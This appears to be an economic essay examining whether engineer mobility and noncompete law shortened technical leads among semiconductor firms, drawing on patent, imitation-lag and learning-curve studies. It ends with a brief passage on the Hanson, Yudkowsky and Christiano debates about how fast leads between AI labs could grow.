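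This work appeared after the critics wrote, and it addresses several of their complaints. The critics also targeted two other studies. Samila and Sorenson (2011) found that venture capital produced fewer new firms and patents in states that enforced noncompetes. Garmaise studied executives at public companies, using a twelve-question score of each state's noncompete law and changes to the law in Texas, Florida and Louisiana.

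| Criticism | Studies it targets | How later work answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers misjudged how strict each state was | Stuart and Sorenson, Samila and Sorenson, Marx and colleagues, Garmaise | Partly. Johnson and colleagues use a more detailed score based on legal scholars' work, but nobody has checked such scores against a large sample of court cases |
| States differ in many ways besides their law | Stuart and Sorenson, Samila and Sorenson | Largely. Johnson and colleagues study changes in law within states |
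| One state and very few moves | Marx and colleagues | Yes. Johnson and colleagues cover every state from 1991 to 2014 |
| No data on who had a noncompete | All except Garmaise | Yes for recruiters, whose contracts Cowgill and colleagues assigned at random. Not for engineers |
| Firms may patent less because they can keep more secrets | Samila and Sorenson | Largely. Johnson and colleagues find a fall even in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything |

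Johnson and colleagues found no sign that firms relied more on trade secrets after the law became stricter. But they also cite Kang and Lee (2022), who found that California firms did trade off patents against secrecy when noncompetes there became harder to enforce. Some of the 16 to 18 percent fall in patents could therefore reflect firms keeping more inventions secret rather than inventing less.

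The Michigan study also found no immediate shift in patenting. Michigan's patenting kept pace with a weighted average of the comparison states until 1995, then fell behind, partly because California's was booming. This pattern is compatible with an effect that grows slowly, but it does not help confirm one.

The larger problem for the semiconductor precedent is that patents leave out most tacit know-how, and these data start more than twenty years after Intel was founded. Johnson and colleagues' findings make it much more believable that mobility spreads usable ideas in general, but they can't establish how much it mattered in the Valley in the 1960s.

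### Does free movement discourage research?

Gilson accepted that companies gain less from funding original research when their employees can freely join competitors, which is the traditional defense of noncompetes. Suppose a new process costs $5 million to develop and earns its owner an extra $2 million a year until competitors have it too. A company that expects a three-year lead will develop the process, because it would earn $6 million. If departing engineers would shorten the lead to two years, the company would earn only $4 million and wouldn't develop the process, so there would be no know-how to spread.

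But free movement can also make research cheaper. If the company can hire people who have already solved half the problem elsewhere, the process might cost $3.5 million instead, which makes it worth developing even with a two-year lead. So we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Most of the evidence suggests that noncompetes encourage established companies to invest, but researchers disagree about what they invest in. Johnson and colleagues found that when the law became stricter, public companies increased intangible investment, which includes research, but didn't change their spending on buildings and equipment. They report that Jeffers (2023), using a slightly different method, instead found more physical investment and no change in intangible investment. Garmaise found that under strict enforcement, companies were more likely to invest in their employees' skills but spent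 less on research. He reasons that executives who can't leave have less reason to improve their own skills, which makes research less worthwhile for the company.

Garmaise's finding on research relies on legal changes in only three states, so the result from Johnson and colleagues probably deserves more weight. In their data, the same public companies that invested more still produced fewer patents. A likely reason is that noncompetes also stopped them from hiring. One of the Michigan lawyers said employers liked noncompetes as a "hiring shield" but realized they had lost a "hiring sword".

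Investors also seem to place a lower value on inventions made under noncompetes. Democracy Journal's *What's the Not-So-Big Idea?* describes a 2025 article in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* that used stock-market reactions to patent announcements. The article concluded that noncompetes reduce the value companies get from their investment, because employees have weaker incentives and ideas spread less.

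Baslandze and Vardishvili measured more directly how much departures hurt the old employer. Using patents from 1976 to 2006, they counted a new firm as a spin-out if at least one inventor on its first patent application had previously invented for another firm. They found 18,012 spin-outs, or 28 percent of patenting firms. These firms survived longer, grew faster and filed better patents than other new firms, and those whose parent firms had stronger technology did best. Klepper had found much the same in the semiconductor and car industries.

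Baslandze and Vardishvili isolated a spin-out's effect on its parent by comparing companies whose inventors left to form spin-outs with companies whose inventors left for established firms. The parents of spin-outs fell behind for a while. In the economic model fitted to these data, a parent's innovation drops by roughly 13 percentage points when the inventor leaves and recovers over about five years. Fairchild's MOS work seems to have followed this pattern after Frank Wanlass left, but it is only one example.

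Departures can therefore shorten a technical lead both by helping the follower and by slowing the leader. People who cite the precedent usually mention only the first effect. Five years is also a long time in semiconductors, where Texas Instruments' lead in silicon transistors lasted two or three. But the definition of a spin-out here is very loose. A company counts even if its founders came from elsewhere and merely hired one experienced inventor, so the average may be a poor guide to what happens when eight senior people leave together.

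In the model, annual economic growth would be 0.33 percentage points lower without any spin-outs. If spin-outs could form without harming their parents, growth would be 0.22 points higher, so the harm to established firms noticeably slows growth. Ending noncompetes in an economy with average American enforcement would add 0.10 points to annual growth, making the economy about 2 percent larger after two decades. If the law were initially as strict as Florida's, ending them would add up to 0.28 points.

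These gains depend on the model's assumption that founders who leave a company with a bigger technological lead are more likely to start a good firm because they take its knowledge with them. The patent data can't test that assumption. As with Klepper's results, strong parent companies may have strong spin-outs partly because they hire people who would have founded good firms anyway. If that explains much of the pattern, making it easier to leave would spread less know-how than the model predicts, while the old employer would still lose the person.

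## How long technical leads lasted in semiconductors

The third premise of the precedent argument is that technical leads were short and that mobility kept them short. The most direct measure of a lead is the imitation lag, the time between one firm's first commercial use of an innovation and a rival's first use of it. In semiconductors, the known lags range from almost nothing to nearly five years. Much of the difference arises because a rival could often sell a similar device quickly but took longer to make it as cheaply as the leader did.

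### Rivals inside the United States

Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, lists the main firms behind each important device and the year they first produced it for sale. For several types of integrated circuit, more than one firm started in the same year. Signetics and Philco both began producing diode-transistor logic, an early standard design for switching circuits, in 1962. Sylvania, Transitron, Signetics and TRW all began producing its faster successor, transistor-transistor logic, in 1964. Any lead among these firms lasted less than a year. Companies so often worked in parallel that Lake sometimes had to look for a neutral source on who had been first.

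Patents did little to slow rivals down. Lake cites a 1969 article by the chip designer Hans Camenzind, "An Industry of Copycats", for the view that a patent could hardly protect a product from being copied within six months. A new process was safe only if it contained a secret that competitors couldn't work out.

Other American leads lasted longer. Texas Instruments led for two to three years with the silicon transistor, and Intel led for four years and eight months with the 386. The 386 was unusually hard to match because AMD's version had to run the same software and therefore reproduce the behavior of one particular design. A company entering the market for logic circuits had much more freedom in its design.

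These cases are too few for a reliable average, and dates given only by year hide leads of several months. Silicon-gate MOS, an improved way of building MOS circuits, is a good example of how know-how could spread when people changed firms. Lake credits it to Bell Labs, Intel and Fairchild in 1969. Intel was then about a year old, and could hardly have matched Fairchild so soon without the know-how its founders brought from there. But only one of the four firms behind transistor-transistor logic, Signetics, was a Fairchild spin-out.

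### Rivals selling in Britain

Lake measured lags in Britain more precisely, using company visits, trade journals and sellers' lists to work out when each firm began selling each device in commercial quantities. The table gives some of the results, with both lags measured from the device's first commercial sale anywhere in the world.

| Device | Months until the first sale in Britain | Years until half the eventual sellers had entered | Eventual sellers |
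|---|---|---|---|
| Point-contact transistor, the original Bell Labs type | 15 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Diffused mesa transistor, the type before the planar transistor | 12 | 3.1 | 17 |
| Planar transistor | 15 | 3.6 | 37 |
| Epitaxial transistor, built on a thin layer of grown crystal | 8 | 2.4 | 25 |
| p-MOS integrated circuit, the earliest MOS type | 14 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Tunnel diode, a very fast diode from Sony in Japan | 27 | 4.5 | 15 |
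| Unijunction transistor, a specialized switching device | 79 | 9.2 | 5 |

For 20 semiconductor innovations, the first sale in Britain came after 1.4 years on average, and half the eventual sellers had entered the market within 3.2 years. Widely used devices reached Britain fastest, while the unijunction transistor took more than six years, perhaps because few companies thought it worth selling.

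The first sale is a poor guide to how fast rivals caught up, because the innovator could make that sale itself. Lake's figures for companies based in Britain are a better guide. The first three British-based firms took an average of about two years to catch up on the devices of 1950 to 1963, and 2.8 years on the integrated circuits of 1964 to 1968. The first three American firms reached the British market about six to eight months before them with the devices of 1959 to 1968, and about two months before them with the one later device that Lake included.

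British companies stayed this close mainly through licenses and their own research. British licensees entered 3.3 years after a device first appeared, compared with 4.6 years for firms that only exported to Britain. Where more British firms held licenses, sellers entered closer together, but the first seller didn't enter any sooner. Lake suggests that some firms may have put off their own work until they could get a license.

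### How fast secrets leak in other industries

Whether a lag of a year or two is short depends on how it compares with other industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for a 1985 article on how quickly their secrets reached competitors. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year.

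Firms that have the information they need to imitate a product still have to spend time and money doing so. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators took about 70 percent as long as the innovator to get from the start of applied research to the first sale, and their costs were about 65 percent of the innovator's. For half the products, though, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken.

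A rough calculation combining the two studies shows how leaks could shrink a lead to a few months. Suppose a company takes 36 months to bring a chip to market after deciding to develop it. A rival hears of the decision after 15 months, starts at once and takes 70 percent as long, or about 25 months. The rival launches in month 40, four months behind. If it had started only when the chip went on sale, it would have been 25 months behind. So the length of a lead depends heavily on when rivals become convinced that an idea is worth copying.

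Patents usually added little delay in these industries. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. In about one-seventh of the 48 cases, however, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that was not in any patent. A departing engineer could take this kind of know-how to a competitor.

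Lags measured from patent citations are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common delay before one firm cites another's technology is 4.8 years. That figure isn't comparable with Mansfield's, because a firm that cites an idea has already had time to build on it.

The leads of American chip makers therefore look fairly ordinary. The half-year lead in the first integrated circuits was short, but the lead in the silicon transistor lasted two to three years. The firms Mansfield studied came from many industries, most with far less job-hopping than Silicon Valley, and their secrets still got out in about a year.

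### Making the same chip as cheaply

A competitor that has started selling a chip may still be far behind in making it. If 40 of every 100 chips work at the leader's factory and 10 of every 100 work at the competitor's, each working chip costs the competitor four times as much. These gaps could be large because typical yields (the share of chips that work) rose from under 1 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1965 and 40 percent in 1970, according to figures Lake cites.

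Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied how firms closed technical gaps. They used quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992 by 32 makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. The data cover seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits). On average, a firm's costs fell by 20 percent each time its experience doubled.

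Experience included other firms' output as well as the firm's own. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much each chip made elsewhere counted, and the answer averaged about 0.3 of a chip made in-house. In simplified form,

experience = own past output + 0.3 × everyone else's past output.

Suppose the industry has made 40 million chips, of which the leader made 10 million and a follower 2 million. If each chip made by a competitor adds 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, the leader's experience is 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 19 million chips, and the follower's is 2 + 0.3 × 38, or 13.4 million. With costs falling 20 percent per doubling of experience, the leader's costs are about 11 percent lower than the follower's. They would be 40 percent lower if firms learned only from their own output. Knowledge spillovers therefore remove most of the leader's cost advantage in this example,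 even though each firm learns much more from its own chips than from its competitors'.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly buyers responded to price. Under other reasonable assumptions about buyers, the weight on other firms' output ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4, so the main result holds, but the exact size of the spillover is uncertain.

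*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what a firm learns while developing a process is specific to the site where it did the work, and that the firm loses this knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. If a firm can't fully transfer a process between its own sites, an engineer who joins a competitor probably can't fully transfer it either.

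### Whether a lead carried over to the next generation

A short lead can still matter a great deal if it helps the same firm get ahead again. Irwin and Klenow found little sign of this in memory chips. They could test seven cases, and experience with one generation clearly lowered costs in the next in only two of them, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Seven companies with no DRAM experience entered successfully with the 64K generation, while five others left.

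Other memory chips may have been different. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, which keep their contents when the power is off. He agrees that firms learned mostly from their own production, but found that learning carried over widely from one generation of chips to the next. The DRAM findings therefore can't safely be generalized to the whole industry.

Lake's data suggest that the move to integrated circuits changed the ranking of firms more than the move to the planar process had. Lake scored the 17 American firms most active in Britain on how early they introduced devices of each period. The correlation between their scores for planar devices and for earlier devices was 0.68, but between planar devices and integrated circuits it was only 0.19, so planar scores accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in integrated-circuit scores. Around 1970 Texas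 Instruments, a leader in the older bipolar circuits, had only two standard products in large-scale MOS integration, while General Instrument, Philco-Ford and Hughes, which had invested less in bipolar circuits, had forty between them.

*The making of high-tech clusters* (Zeng, 2024), a draft paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, provides the best evidence on the other side. Before Fairchild's planar process, laboratories worked with both silicon and germanium, and it wasn't obvious which would win. The process worked only with silicon, because germanium doesn't form a suitable oxide. Laboratories that had happened to patent with silicon in a given research field between 1954 and 1957 therefore got a partly accidental head start in that field.

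Among laboratories that eventually patented something related to microchips in a field, those with silicon experience did so about three years earlier. After Fairchild's arrival, their firms sold about 14 percent more product lines in those fields than would be expected from the germanium patents. The advantage lasted, and the gap in new product designs was larger after 1961 than before. The silicon laboratories' best patents also became more influential. In fields where laboratories never took up microchips, silicon experience made almost no difference, which supports Zeng's view that the head start was responsible.

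But these results don't show that the leading companies stayed ahead of their rivals. Zeng's statistical model controls for anything that affected a whole company in a given year, so it largely compares a company's silicon fields with its germanium fields. A company could keep doing better in silicon than in germanium while falling behind its rivals overall. Zeng's main sample also includes only laboratories that survived the whole period, so any early leader that collapsed is missing.

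The leaders also presented more technical details at engineering conferences in the fields where they were ahead. Zeng finds that they mostly described fabrication techniques that could attract customers, and shared less of the experimental detail that would have helped direct competitors. This fits the reasoning behind informal know-how trading, in which engineers share information that does their employer little harm.

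### Commercial leads

Market shares changed more slowly than technical leads, at least for the most successful company. In Klepper's figures, Texas Instruments held between 15 and 20 percent of the semiconductor market from 1957 to 1990, although its lead in silicon transistors had already ended by 1957. It kept that share through several changes of technology, some of which other companies led.

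However, early leaders did not always keep their position. Transitron and Hughes were also among the leaders in the late 1950s, but their market shares collapsed. Fairchild's share never passed 13 percent and had fallen to 7 percent by 1980, when four of its spin-outs together held 32 percent.

Fairchild's former employees took the market from the company that trained them, while Texas Instruments, which had few spin-outs, kept its share. This seems to support the precedent argument, but Fairchild might have lost share even if everyone had stayed, because of its troubles with its parent company. We also can't tell from the rise of the spin-outs how long any of Fairchild's technical leads lasted.

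Most memory chip makers didn't stay in the market long. Of the 32 DRAM makers in Irwin and Klenow's data, only Texas Instruments, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC sold all seven generations of chips.

Companies that introduced devices early did tend to sell more. Among the 15 companies with the largest semiconductor sales in Britain in 1972, Lake's score for early introductions accounted for about half of the variation in sales. But the score also rises with the number of devices a firm introduced, and a firm with more products would be expected to sell more. Larger American companies also scored better, so the correlation may be due as much to size helping firms introduce devices early as to early introductions helping them grow.

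British companies could match a device and still lose the market for it. American firms that arrived late often offered lower prices or more sophisticated versions. The number of independent, British-owned semiconductor makers fell from twelve to three, even though British-based firms as a group had introduced new devices in Britain somewhat earlier than the average American firm.

### What a lag is worth

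How much a lag matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. If performance doubles at a steady rate, a firm that is a certain time behind has the performance the leader had that long ago. The leader's advantage is then

performance ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

With a lag of 12 months, the leader's product is twice as good (2¹) if performance doubles every 12 months, and about 1.4 times as good (2^0.5) if it doubles every 24 months. At a doubling time of 24 months, AMD's 56-month delay with the 386 would amount to a factor of about five. The formula works for any technology that improves steadily, including AI models, but it assumes that the follower improves along the same path and at the same rate as the leader.

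It also leaves out how customers use the performance. Texas Instruments' silicon transistor worked at temperatures that germanium couldn't withstand, which opened up the military market. A germanium transistor twice as good in every other respect would still have failed at those temperatures. For a cheap radio, by contrast, a customer might not have paid extra for a transistor that was twice as fast.

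The value of a lead also depended on how long the product sold. Irwin and Klenow put the life of a memory chip generation at three to five years, so a 12-month lead covered between a fifth and a third of it. That was also the most profitable part, because the first producer could charge a monopoly price until competitors arrived. Even a one-year lead could therefore earn a company a large share of the product's total earnings.

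### Whether mobility shortened the leads

Rivals usually brought out a comparable device soon after the first company did, and in logic circuits the gap was sometimes too short to measure. Cost advantages shrank as competitors learned from the whole industry's output. But a company could hold a lead for years when rivals had to match one particular design, and a large market share could last for decades. The first half of the third premise is therefore roughly right for technical leads, if "short" means up to about three years.

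The second half, that mobility was responsible, has much weaker support. Irwin and Klenow found that DRAM makers learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. If job-hopping were the main reason firms caught up, they should have learned more from domestic competitors, since engineers change jobs mostly within a country. Engineers in Japan changed employers less often than those in the United States, yet Japanese firms' costs fell about as fast with experience. Gruber also found that it made little difference whether the other firms were domestic or foreign.

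This evidence doesn't isolate learning within Silicon Valley, because the American memory makers included companies in Texas, Arizona and Idaho. Some engineers also took their know-how abroad, as Song and colleagues showed for Korea and Taiwan. Irwin and Klenow say their results can't show whether know-how spread through job changes, joint ventures or conversations between engineers. They tested whether joint-venture partners learned more from each other, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell.

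Mobility may also have shortened leads because spin-outs increased the number of firms trying to catch up. Suppose each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of matching a new chip within a year. With three rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. With ten, it is 89 percent, even if the ten know no more about the leader's process than the three did. Lake observed this pressure on British companies, which faced a constant supply of new American competitors, including small groups that had broken away from larger firms.

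To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how long rivals in Silicon Valley and equally capable rivals elsewhere took to match the same innovations, and which of them had hired people from the leader. Lake's American dates are too coarse for this, and the DRAM data begin in 1974, six years after Intel was founded.

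## How similar the firms' strategies were

The fourth premise of the precedent argument is that movement between firms kept their strategies similar. Firms can share a basic technology, such as building a circuit in one piece of silicon. They can also make similar products with it, such as memory chips or amplifiers, or join research to manufacturing in similar ways, for example by giving one team both jobs. Silicon Valley's firms mostly shared a basic technology. They differed more in their products and in how they organized research, sometimes because their founders had left an earlier employer to do something differently.

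### Who started with monolithic circuits

A company entering the integrated-circuit business in the 1960s could make monolithic, hybrid or film circuits. Hybrid circuits had separate transistors mounted on a ceramic base with printed wiring, and film circuits had components built up in thin layers. Among Klepper's 623 firms, 92 percent of those in Silicon Valley started with monolithic circuits, compared with 47 percent of those elsewhere.

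Klepper estimates that, after allowing for each firm's year of entry and earlier products, the odds of starting with monolithic circuits were still about 13 times as high in the Valley as outside the four main electronics regions. Timing could otherwise explain some of this gap, because monolithic circuits were taking over while the Valley's share of the industry was growing. Firms that already made transistors were also more likely to start with monolithic circuits, since the planar process made both.

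Having many chip companies nearby doesn't seem to have been enough to make firms start with monolithic circuits. Boston and New York each had about as many entrants as the Valley, or more, but firms there were no more likely to start with these circuits than firms in places with little electronics industry. Los Angeles firms were only slightly more likely to do so. Klepper's explanation is that nearly all the Valley's firms descended from Fairchild.

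He accepts that the figures would look the same if Fairchild's know-how had reached its neighbors in some other way. To tell the difference, he needed Valley spin-outs whose parents made other kinds of circuit, but nearly every spin-out he could identify had started with monolithic circuits, as had its parent.

Of the 294 firms that did not make monolithic circuits at entry, only 13 percent, or about 38, ever did. Former transistor makers were more likely to switch, but firms in the Valley were not. *Spinoffs and the ascension of Silicon Valley* (Cheyre, Kowalski and Veloso, 2015) likewise found no sign that being in a cluster helped firms that started behind catch up. It covers the same industry and years, and Kowalski had helped collect Klepper's data, so it is not really independent confirmation.

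These results suggest that firms got the know-how for monolithic circuits more from their founders than from their neighbors. But the evidence about neighbors is thin. Because so many Valley firms started with monolithic circuits, only about seven of the 294 firms were in the Valley. At a rate of 13 percent, we would expect about one of the seven to switch. If being in the Valley had doubled that rate, we would expect about two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

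Klepper's data may also miss some switches, because the directory he used began listing integrated circuits only in 1965. A firm that had switched before then looks as if it started with monolithic circuits. Some firms may also not have wanted to switch. Once Klepper allowed for firms' backgrounds, those that started with other circuits left the industry at about the same rate as those that started with monolithic ones. They could evidently survive on hybrids, although none of the 294 ever reached the top 20 in sales.

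### Products and the reasons for leaving

Klepper reports that he, Jon Kowalski and Francisco Veloso also found that a spin-out was significantly more likely to make a specific type of circuit if its parent made it. The obvious reason is shared know-how, but a new firm could also have copied its parent's chips because customers wanted a second supplier.

This overlap doesn't necessarily mean the firms had similar strategies. Klepper describes how the head of National's analog division left to found Linear Technology. Analog chips handle continuously varying signals, such as sound, and the founder thought National treated them as a way to get into a better business. Wilfred Corrigan ran Fairchild until its new French owner brought in its own managers. He then founded LSI Logic to make chips designed for particular uses, a market Fairchild had tried and abandoned. A count of shared products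 would make Linear Technology look much like National, even though its founder left because he disagreed with National about which products mattered.

We would expect this mixture under Klepper's later theory of spin-outs, in which people leave because a manager rejects their ideas. People propose ideas that draw on what they already know, so a new firm will often use its parent's technology for something the parent has refused to do. Klepper also says that the leading spin-outs widened the range of products made in the Valley and pushed existing firms to widen theirs. A spin-out and its parent could therefore start out different and become more alike as the parent caught up.

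### Intel and memory chips

Intel was a spin-out that resembled its parent in one respect but not another. In the memorial article *Gordon Moore*, Moore describes the founders' business plan as "very general". It committed them only to working with silicon and making "interesting products", but they still raised $2.5 million.

Noyce and Moore chose memory chips but were unsure how to make them. Fairchild's strength was in bipolar circuits, the older and faster type, but Moore's laboratory there had also studied MOS circuits. According to EEJournal, Intel tried both. Its first products were two small bipolar memories, followed by a MOS chip that stored 256 bits. The MOS chip was too slow and too small for a large computer's main memory, and it didn't sell well. But it used the silicon-gate process, which Federico Faggin had developed at Fairchild just before Noyce and Moore left.

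Intel got its basic technology from Fairchild, but not its choice of business. Holbrook et al. argue that Fairchild was so heavily committed to bipolar circuits that Noyce, Moore and their colleague Andrew Grove found it easier to start a company than to change Fairchild.

Intel's founders also changed how research worked by allowing it only on the factory floor. In Fairchild's early years, one team had handled both research and production for each step of the process. Fairchild later put factories far from its laboratory to find cheaper labor, and the laboratory became increasingly separate from production. Intel's founders rejected the way Fairchild worked in 1968, but their approach was fairly close to how it had worked in 1959.

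### Four firms that knew much the same science

Holbrook and colleagues studied these choices more closely at four early firms. All four had access to much the same science but pursued very different goals.

| Firm | What it already knew | What it chose to make | How it joined research to manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprague Electric | Capacitors (parts that store electric charge) and ceramic circuits | Germanium transistors, then hybrid circuits | Laboratory and factory in different places, with the founder often overruling the head of research |
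| Motorola | Car radios and rugged military equipment | Power devices for radios and cars, then hybrid circuits | Product groups in charge of both from 1958 |
| Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories | Semiconductor theory | The four-layer diode, Shockley's own invention | Research in-house, with production left to other firms where possible |
| Fairchild | Making silicon devices | Silicon transistors, then monolithic circuits | Joint teams for each production step in the early years |

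Each firm chose what suited its existing skills and customers. Sprague licensed a transistor from Philco that was made by chemically etching a thin spot in a piece of germanium and then plating the spot with another metal. Sprague already used similar methods to make capacitors. Motorola wanted parts that would survive in a car or on a battlefield. Shockley had no interest in improving other people's devices.

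Hiring people who knew the new technology did not give Sprague Fairchild's way of working. In 1956 Sprague hired a whole team from Philco to run its new transistor factory. In 1962 it hired another from Westinghouse, which had been working on silicon planar devices. The Westinghouse team got planar devices into production, but relations between the laboratory and the factory worsened. The founder's son, John Sprague, then moved all the semiconductor research into a new plant to bring research and production together. Many people at the plant quit because they didn't want to work under a researcher. Sprague never won a significant share of the market.

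Shockley's laboratory and Fairchild are the clearest evidence that firms with staff in common could have different strategies. Fairchild's founders had worked for Shockley, and the main lesson they took from it was to do the opposite of what he did and bring a product to market.

The comparison probably overstates how much firms differed in general, because Holbrook and colleagues picked these four partly for their diverse backgrounds and fates. Two of them, Motorola and Sprague, were also far from the Valley. Motorola's research manager complained that the laboratory in Phoenix was "inbred", and the companies it learned from, such as RCA and Bell Labs, had fallen behind. A supporter of the fourth premise could reasonably say that Motorola and Sprague differed from Fairchild because too few people moved between them, though that reply doesn't work for Shockley.

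### Inheritance, imitation or a better design

At least three things could explain why so many firms ended up making monolithic circuits. Founders may have brought the know-how from their old employers. Firms may have copied whoever was succeeding. Or monolithic circuits may have been better, so that capable engineers would have chosen them regardless of where they had worked before.

The difference matters because only inheritance requires people to change firms. Imitation is easier when a firm can hire from the rival it wants to copy, but the firm can also buy the rival's chip and study it. If one design is clearly better, firms will converge on it even if nobody changes jobs.

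Inheritance best explains the earliest choices, when nobody could be sure which design would succeed. Berlin notes in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* that Bell Labs made almost all its transistors from germanium in the late 1950s, despite its research on silicon, and that Shockley's laboratory was one of the few firms in the country working in silicon. Fairchild's founders had learned to use silicon there and stayed with it, but they also expected silicon transistors to sell because the devices withstood higher temperatures.

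Starting out at Shockley didn't guarantee success, however. Dean Knapic also left Shockley to start a semiconductor company, a few months after Fairchild's founders did. Berlin uses his company as an example of a firm with the same origins as Fairchild but a much less promising record.

The evidence for imitation is mixed, but Motorola seems to have copied techniques without copying any firm's overall plan. Holbrook and colleagues found that none of the four firms they studied compared a wide range of options or tried to match its competitors. The firms were "too focused on their own challenges to look up." Yet one account they cite describes Motorola's laboratory as taking new technology from elsewhere and making it work, and Klepper says that Motorola entered the open market around 1958 by building on what Texas Instruments and Fairchild had developed.

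Chip History's *Intel's Founding Strategy* goes further, claiming that other Valley spin-outs were emulating Motorola and Texas Instruments while Moore worked out his own approach. If so, the spin-outs were imitating firms they mostly didn't descend from. But the article is about what made Intel special, so its author had a reason to make the other firms sound unoriginal.

Over the long run, there is strong evidence that firms made similar choices because the design was better. Every semiconductor producer eventually adopted the planar process. Among Klepper's firms, the odds of starting with monolithic circuits rose by about 6 percent with each later year of entry, regardless of the firm's location or previous products. But the design's superiority can't explain why firms in the Valley were so much more likely to choose it than firms that entered elsewhere in the same year.

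These explanations can all be true at different times. Founders from Fairchild could have given the Valley its early start with monolithic circuits, and the design's advantages could then have led everyone else to adopt them. Researchers could find out how much each explanation contributed by looking for cases where they imply different results.

| Situation | If firms inherit know-how | If firms imitate | If one design is better |
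|---|---|---|---|
| A parent is using a design that later loses out | Its new spin-outs start with that design too | New spin-outs use whatever is selling best | New spin-outs leave the design as its faults become clear |
| A firm has no founders or staff from the leader | It stays different for a long time | It follows soon after the leader succeeds | It changes even without a leader to follow |
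| Founders leave different departments of one parent | Each new firm makes what its founders worked on | The new firms make similar popular products | The new firms choose the same design for the same use |

Spin-outs that started with their parents' losing designs would be the most useful evidence of inherited know-how. A spin-out that makes its parent's successful product could have inherited the know-how, copied the product or worked out for itself that the product was good. If spin-outs of hybrid circuit makers kept starting with hybrids after monolithic circuits had become cheaper for the same job, inheritance would be the most likely reason. Klepper had too few such firms to check.

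Even then, two firms can be alike because they started from similar positions, a reason that isn't in the table. Sprague and Motorola both favored hybrid circuits in the early 1960s. Neither descended from the other, Holbrook and colleagues found no sign that they were copying each other, and hybrids were not the better design in the end. But both firms had experience with ceramics and printed circuits, and customers who wanted reliable parts soon.

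### Did the differences speed up progress?

Holbrook and colleagues argue that the industry gained from having firms that disagreed. When nobody knows which approach will work, trying several makes it more likely that one of them is good. Suppose the value of each approach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others. If four firms all try the same approach, the industry gets 50 on average, compared with 80 if they try four different ones and everyone can then adopt the best. In general, the best of n approaches is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average, so the second adds about 17 but the tenth adds less than 1.

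Holbrook and colleagues also point out that a losing approach can supply part of the winning one. Transistors in a monolithic circuit share a piece of silicon, so current can leak between them unless it is blocked. Sprague's chief scientist, Kurt Lehovec, worked out how to block it with diodes, which let current through in only one direction. He received a patent in 1962, and Sprague licensed it widely. Holbrook and colleagues report that every firm making monolithic circuits used his method. Motorola had learned to deposit thin layers of metal for its printed circuits, and manufacturers needed the same skill to connect the components on a chip.

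The Lehovec example is weaker than it looks because Holbrook and colleagues attribute the invention to Lehovec's personal talent rather than to anything special about Sprague, so he might have made it at a firm that was already working on monolithic circuits. Motorola's contribution fits the argument better because it came directly from years of work on a competing approach. But we can't tell from four firms how much slower progress would have been if they had all followed Fairchild, or how much effort they would have saved.

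The firms' customers also caused much of the variety. Each branch of the armed services ran its own program to make circuits smaller, and its officers paid for several approaches at once in case some failed. The same officers passed information between the firms they funded. Without these officers, or the licenses and conferences that also spread information, each firm would have had only its own results to build on.

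Engineers who changed employers also made the firms' strategies more varied. Shockley and others at Bell Labs had long rejected Gordon Teal's ideas about growing very pure crystals. Teal took the ideas to Texas Instruments, where they led to the silicon transistor. Jack Kilby became disenchanted with the hybrid circuits he worked on at a small company in Milwaukee, and came up with his integrated circuit after Texas Instruments hired him. Both moves initially made the industry's strategies more different, and the strategies became more alike only after the new devices succeeded and other firms began making them.

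## Mobility, law and secrecy among AI labs

The idea that leaks keep any AI lab from getting far ahead goes back at least to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a version of it in a long exchange of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view that various people improve a technology over decades or centuries, and each improvement gives others a starting point for the next. Hanson also thought AI projects able to borrow from one another would beat any project that worked alone.

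A simple model shows what leaks can do. Suppose the leading lab's own research adds 5 points a month to its score on some test, and a follower's research adds 3. Each month, a quarter of whatever gap separates them also leaks to the follower. The gap stops growing once the leak cancels the leader's extra 2 points a month, which happens at 8 points. If only a tenth of the gap leaks each month, it settles at 20 points. In general,

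gap = (leader's own progress − follower's own progress) ÷ share that leaks.

So leaks limit the size of a lead but don't end it, and the limit rises if the leader's research speeds up. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later look at which predictions held up, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought an AI might improve itself "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A leak that takes three months would not help anyone catch up with an AI improving that fast.

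The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expected gradual progress, but for a reason that doesn't depend on leaks. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first. A very capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that slightly less capable ones had already transformed. His test was whether world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Discussing the essay with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that progress had to be so smooth, because chimpanzees are in some ways a slightly worse version of humans and have not transformed the world.

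Short gaps between AI labs would fit both Hanson's view and Christiano's. Only Hanson's view requires know-how to move between labs, so short gaps alone can't show that it does.

### Who leaves, and for where

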